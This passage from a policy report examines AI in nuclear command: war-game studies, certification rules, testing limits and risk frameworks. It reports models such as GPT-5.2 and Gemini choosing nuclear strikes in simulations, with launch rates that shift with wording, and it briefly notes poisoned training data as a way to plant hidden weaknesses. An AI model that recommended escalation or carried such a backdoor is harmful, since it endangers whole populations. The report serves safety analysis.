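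GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

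Payne's 95% and the benchmark's figure of under 2% differ partly because Payne counts whole games and the benchmark counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both players. If each move independently had a 9% chance of involving nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it at least once. That 9% is still well above the benchmark's rate, but Payne's rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game.

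The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced some actions with more extreme ones. Accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. He also expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested, and they have.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides evidence that models' decisions are sensitive to wording. Touchent gave nine models one decision in a fictional board game. The model advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each version of the prompt 30 times in each of four languages.

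| Share of runs that ended in a launch, English → Japanese | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. For Claude Sonnet, the language in which it reasoned had more effect than the language of the prompt. When Touchent told it in English to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs in which it was already winning, compared with 37% when he told it in English to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40% of the English runs, so the instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate even though it said nothing about the crisis.

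The launch rates are weak evidence of the advice models would give in practice, because Touchent removed the strongest practical reason not to launch and presented the decision as a game. He did so partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Claude did not launch in any of its 30 runs in Japanese, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with a true launch rate of up to about 10%.

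None of these rates would apply to a system built to advise nuclear commanders. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and perhaps extra training, any of which could make it more or less cautious. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each configured system separately. Developers could still use the same method to look for unreliable advice without first agreeing on the right answer. A deadline or a different country might justify a different recommendation, but repeating or translating the question should not, so a developer could reject a system whose advice changed in either of those two cases.

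Passing such a test would prove little, particularly for a system that could search for information and operate other programs by itself. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists assumptions behind ordinary testing that may not hold for these systems, including that testers can specify the inputs, that the system behaves the same way when a test is repeated, and that old test results remain valid.

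The number of scenarios also limits what the benchmark can show. Even if experts agreed on what counted as dangerous advice and the benchmark's 76 crisis scenarios were independent, a system that gave no such advice in any of them could still give it in up to about 4% of similar crises. Lowering that figure would take many more scenarios, and testers would have to show that the scenarios resembled the crises in which a president might actually use the system.

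## Certification, safety reviews and risk frameworks for nuclear systems

Tests cannot show that warning software is safe in every condition, so officials must decide how much evidence is enough. In the United States they do this through certification, which is built around the weapons themselves. Its public rules are strict about software that could arm or launch a weapon, but they cover little of the software whose output could lead a president to order a launch.

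### What nuclear surety requires

Nuclear surety is the American programme of measures meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear use while keeping weapons usable when ordered. The main public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as Instruction 3150.02. It sets four standards, under which officials must take measures to prevent:

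- a nuclear explosion from a weapon involved in an accident or jettisoned from an aircraft;
- deliberate arming, launch or release without a valid order;
- inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
- unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

The instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, with no "absolute assurance" that it will not happen.

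The digital part of the fourth standard is new. The old version required only adequate security of the weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance between 1960 and the reissue.

None of the four standards mentions false warnings, so a launch that a president ordered because of a false alarm would not violate any of them. The instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, its means of delivery, and the equipment, facilities, procedures and people that support them. Warning satellites do not obviously fit that definition. The instruction refers officials to a separate, classified directive for the safety of command and control.

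| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The four surety standards | Instruction 3150.02 | Public |
| Certification of Air Force nuclear systems | Air Force Instruction 63-125 | Public |
| Safety of nuclear weapon software | Air Force Manual 91-119 | Public |
| Safety and security of nuclear command and control | Directive S-5210.81 | Classified |
| Control of the use of nuclear weapons | Instruction S-3150.07 | Classified |
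| Security of nuclear command communications | Instruction S-5200.16 | Classified |
| Certification of NC3 systems | Directives and instructions of the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs | Classified |

Outsiders can read how the Air Force checks software that releases a bomb, but not how the government checks software that reports an attack.

### How a system gets certified

Each military service certifies its own nuclear systems. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, sets out a two-stage process.

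In the first stage, design certification, engineers check that the item is compatible with the weapon, and the Air Force Safety Center checks that its design is safe. Another group writes safety rules for the Pentagon to approve, and the Air Force publishes technical manuals. Not every item needs all four of these steps. In the second stage, operational certification, a command trains the first unit to use the system, screens its members for reliability and inspects the unit. Certified equipment and software go on a master list, and units may use only certified items in nuclear operations.

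The warning and communication satellites also need certification, under the classified rules. Hays names three certified systems: the SBIRS warning satellites, the AEHF communication satellites, and the sensors, mostly aboard GPS satellites, that detect nuclear explosions. He describes certification as a formal process to ensure that a system works exactly as intended, even in a crisis or under attack, and fits into the wider command system.

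### The independent check on critical software

The most detailed public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). They centre on "critical signals", the commands that authorise, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Engineers must trace each signal from the person who gives it to the weapon that receives it, and work out how every component along the way could affect it. A component that only passes on an encrypted command has no safety impact, because it cannot meaningfully alter the command.

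The Safety Center then chooses one of three levels of checking.

| Level | Who does the work | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | An independent team | The software does what it should and nothing else, and nobody has sabotaged it |
| Nuclear safety analysis and technical evaluation | An independent team | The software meets its safety requirements |
| Regression testing | Usually the developer | A change elsewhere has not disturbed the critical signals |

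The team that performs a cross-check analysis must come from a different company or government organisation than the developer. The developer cannot hire former members of the team for the same programme for at least three years. The team keeps its tests secret from the developer so that the developer cannot write software merely to pass them. It examines the source code, which must be intelligible, and devises its own searches for sabotage. Finally, it rebuilds the program from the source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer delivered. If the two differ, the delivered program might not be the one the team checked.

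These rules apply to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a weapon, and to software connected to it. The list does not mention software that detects missiles or assesses warnings. The manual exempts software for planning aircraft missions, on the grounds that the operator who enters the target supplies the human intent. Officials could use the same reasoning to exempt a program that advises a president, since the president makes the decision. The argument would be weak for any program whose output people tend to accept without checking.

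Another rule in the manual would be worth applying to missile warning. If a weapon gets its position from two independent sources that use different physics, such as inertial sensors and radar, the Air Force may not need to evaluate each source fully. But the software that combines them would "most likely" need a cross-check analysis, the strictest level. Missile warning similarly relies on software that merges reports from infrared and radar sensors. The classified rules may already treat that software the same way.

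### Why learned models fit badly

Fixed, rule-based software suits certification and safety review well. A reviewer can match each requirement to a piece of code and a test, and repeating the test should give the same result. After a change, engineers can trace which parts it affects and retest those.

A learned model can be repeatable too, if its developers freeze it after training. Reviewers can then confirm that the installed file is identical to the one they tested, but they would struggle to understand what it contains. The Department of the Air Force counts data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so it would presumably count a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has at least millions of weights, and no reviewer can read them as an engineer reads code.

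Rebuilding the model is also harder than rebuilding an ordinary program. Training twice on the same data often gives slightly different weights, unless the developers control every source of randomness. A search for sabotage would have to cover the training data as well as the code. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists poisoned training data as one way an attacker could plant a hidden weakness. Because retraining can change any of the model's answers, engineers cannot limit retesting to a small part of the model.

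Frequent updates make certification harder even without machine learning. If developers released a new version every month and a full independent analysis took six months, the approved version would always be about six releases old. The Air Force would have to choose between running older software and checking new software less thoroughly. The process can adapt to some extent, since its 2022 amendment added rules for continuous delivery, in which developers release small changes often. In June 2025 Air Force engineers were rewriting the whole manual and expected to publish it that year, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

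### How much an uncertified sensor should count

The United States is also launching networks of smaller warning satellites faster than it is deciding how to certify them. Hays points out that a report from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. He asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from newer networks that have not been through the same certification process.

Bayes' rule gives part of an answer. Suppose a certified satellite raises an alarm that has a 1% chance of being real, as in the earlier single-sensor example. An uncertified network covers the same area and would detect 90% of attacks, but nobody knows how often it would confirm a false alarm.

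| How often the network wrongly confirms a false alarm | Chance of a real attack if it confirms the alarm | Chance of a real attack if it detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 0.1% |

A confirmation could be very weak or very strong evidence, depending on the unknown error rate. Certification should narrow that range. The last column hardly changes, because the value of silence depends mainly on what share of attacks the network would detect. Engineers can estimate that share from test launches, at least for familiar missiles.

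This suggests using uncertified data to question an alarm but not to increase confidence in one. But an enemy who could disable or hack the network might make a real attack look like a false alarm, and an uncertified network may be less protected against this. If the network shows no sign of an attack, officers should therefore check again rather than dismiss the alarm.

The rule would not settle what to do when the uncertified network is the first to report an attack. The network might have detected a new kind of weapon that older satellites had missed, or it might be wrong. If its satellites use infrared, as SBIRS does, agreement between the two systems would not satisfy dual phenomenology.

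### What outside reviews have found

GAO's reports from the 1980s described specific weaknesses in NORAD's computers. Recent public audits deal more with management. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO has recommended that the Pentagon give Congress more information about the cost and schedule of NC3 systems. GAO's June 2024 review of weapons programmes suggested that some of these systems could face delays and higher costs.

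The Pentagon's inspector general has examined individual sensors. Hays cites a 2018 evaluation of the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions to argue that their modernisation has lagged and that they could become a weak link. In 2024 the inspector general also evaluated the engineering work that keeps the early warning radars running, and released an unclassified summary. Late or poorly maintained equipment can cause failures, but audits of this kind do not give the public a rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

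Congress ordered a broader, independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the integrated warning network in section 1644 of the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Its purpose was to prevent cyberattacks and other problems that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed this "failsafe review", which includes the warning network even though the four surety standards do not mention it.

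The Congressional Research Service described the review's mandate in August 2025 but reported no findings. When the Pentagon revised the surety standards in December 2024, it addressed digital threats, one of the review's main subjects, but its announcement did not mention the review. Outsiders therefore have no good basis for crediting the review with the change or judging whether it examined machine-learning software.

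Congress also requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 could withstand cyberattacks, and the Pentagon's testing director reports on trials of nuclear command systems in realistic combat conditions. These checks are valuable, but they focus mainly on hostile action. Warning systems can also fail without being attacked, as they did when the moon over Greenland and sunlit clouds over Montana caused false alarms.

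### Three ways to rate a use of AI

In February 2025, 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks discussed AI in nuclear command at a workshop in Washington. They knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging proposed uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The workshop report, the federation's policy memo and Hays's 2026 paper each offer a way to fill that gap.

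The Space Force's program for filtering out false missile tracks is a useful test case, partly because it is unclear whether the program hides doubtful tracks or only labels them.

| | Workshop report | Policy memo | Hays's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Areas of nuclear command | AI systems proposed for nuclear use | Particular procedures |
| Scale | Lower or higher risk, without a formal scale | No scale; tests for three hazards | Low, medium or high, according to the consequences |
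| Who would apply it | NC3 organisations, with other agencies | The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command | Not specified |
| Likely result for the filter | Low risk by category, higher by the participants' own criteria | High stakes, with strict oversight | Medium, or high if it drove a launch decision |

The workshop report groups early warning with the low-stakes uses, apparently referring to older, rule-based software. But participants were more concerned about outputs that support a rapid decision and that people cannot validate. A filter that hid tracks would meet both conditions. One that only labelled them would still support a rapid decision, but an officer could check the labels.

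The Federation of American Scientists memo instead puts early warning among the uses with "significantly higher stakes". It proposes testing each system for invented outputs, for its effect on the people who use it, and for resistance to attack. The first test is designed for software that generates text or images and would need adapting for a filter that sorts tracks. The second is more useful here because it would involve operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, conditions that most laboratory studies of automation bias leave out.

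The closest entry in Hays's table is automated sorting of information that changes how leaders see a situation, which he rates medium risk. He reserves the high rating for uses such as automated threat assessments and launch-on-warning decisions based on opaque models. The filter could move from medium to high risk without any change to its code if commanders began to treat the tracks it kept as confirmed missiles.

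All three proposals put great weight on human judgement, so the filter would look safer if it left doubtful tracks on the screen. They are less helpful for choosing its threshold, since none sets separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms, and a stricter filter causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Hays's scale measures consequences, not likelihood, so a filter that discarded one real missile in ten would get the same rating as one that discarded one in a million. His table is only illustrative, and an agency could add error rates to it.

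Only the workshop report recommends comparing AI with other solutions before adopting it. For the filter, the alternatives might include hiring more operators or requiring another scan before a track appears. The memo is clearer about who should act, and would have five defence and nuclear offices write the framework, including Strategic Command and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. However, Strategic Command would then help assess tools it wants to use. The Air Force bars developers from checking their own critical software, which suggests adding a reviewer with no stake in the result.

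### Whether more safeguards make the system safer

Those who argue that existing procedures can handle these risks draw on high-reliability theory. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s found that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, learn from mistakes and have people and equipment back one another up. Nuclear surety has many of these features, and no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authorisation.

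The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents eventually, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and events move too fast for anyone to step in. Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's.

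Added safeguards can introduce new kinds of failure. NORAD's routine line-test messages were meant to reveal broken connections, but in 1980 they falsely indicated an attack. Hays argues that layers of fail-safes, authentication steps and automated signals in command centres can also raise the risk of a mistaken launch in a crisis.

Whether a new safeguard helps depends on how good the system already is. Suppose a check stops 90% of existing false alarms but causes a new one every 50 years. A system with one false alarm a year would improve to about one every eight years, but a system with only one a century would worsen to about one every 48 years.

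People can also become less careful when they know that someone else is checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. If two reviewers each catch 90% of faults independently, only 1% get past both. If shirking reduces each reviewer's catch rate to 60%, 16% get through, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer working alone. The Air Force's insistence on separate teams protects against shared mistakes, but not against social shirking.

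The optimists' evidence is strongest for the weapons themselves, where the rules are strict and the record is long. Warning systems have a more mixed record. People caught every serious false alarm, as high-reliability theory would predict, but some of those alarms began in tests and safeguards, as Perrow would expect. Neither theory predicts how often such failures should occur, so a few incidents are not enough to show which is right.

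Better evidence probably exists in classified files. The Air Force could count how many faults its independent teams find, how many appear later in certified software, and how many come from the safety features themselves. That last count would be especially useful before engineers add a second learned model to detect the first one's errors.
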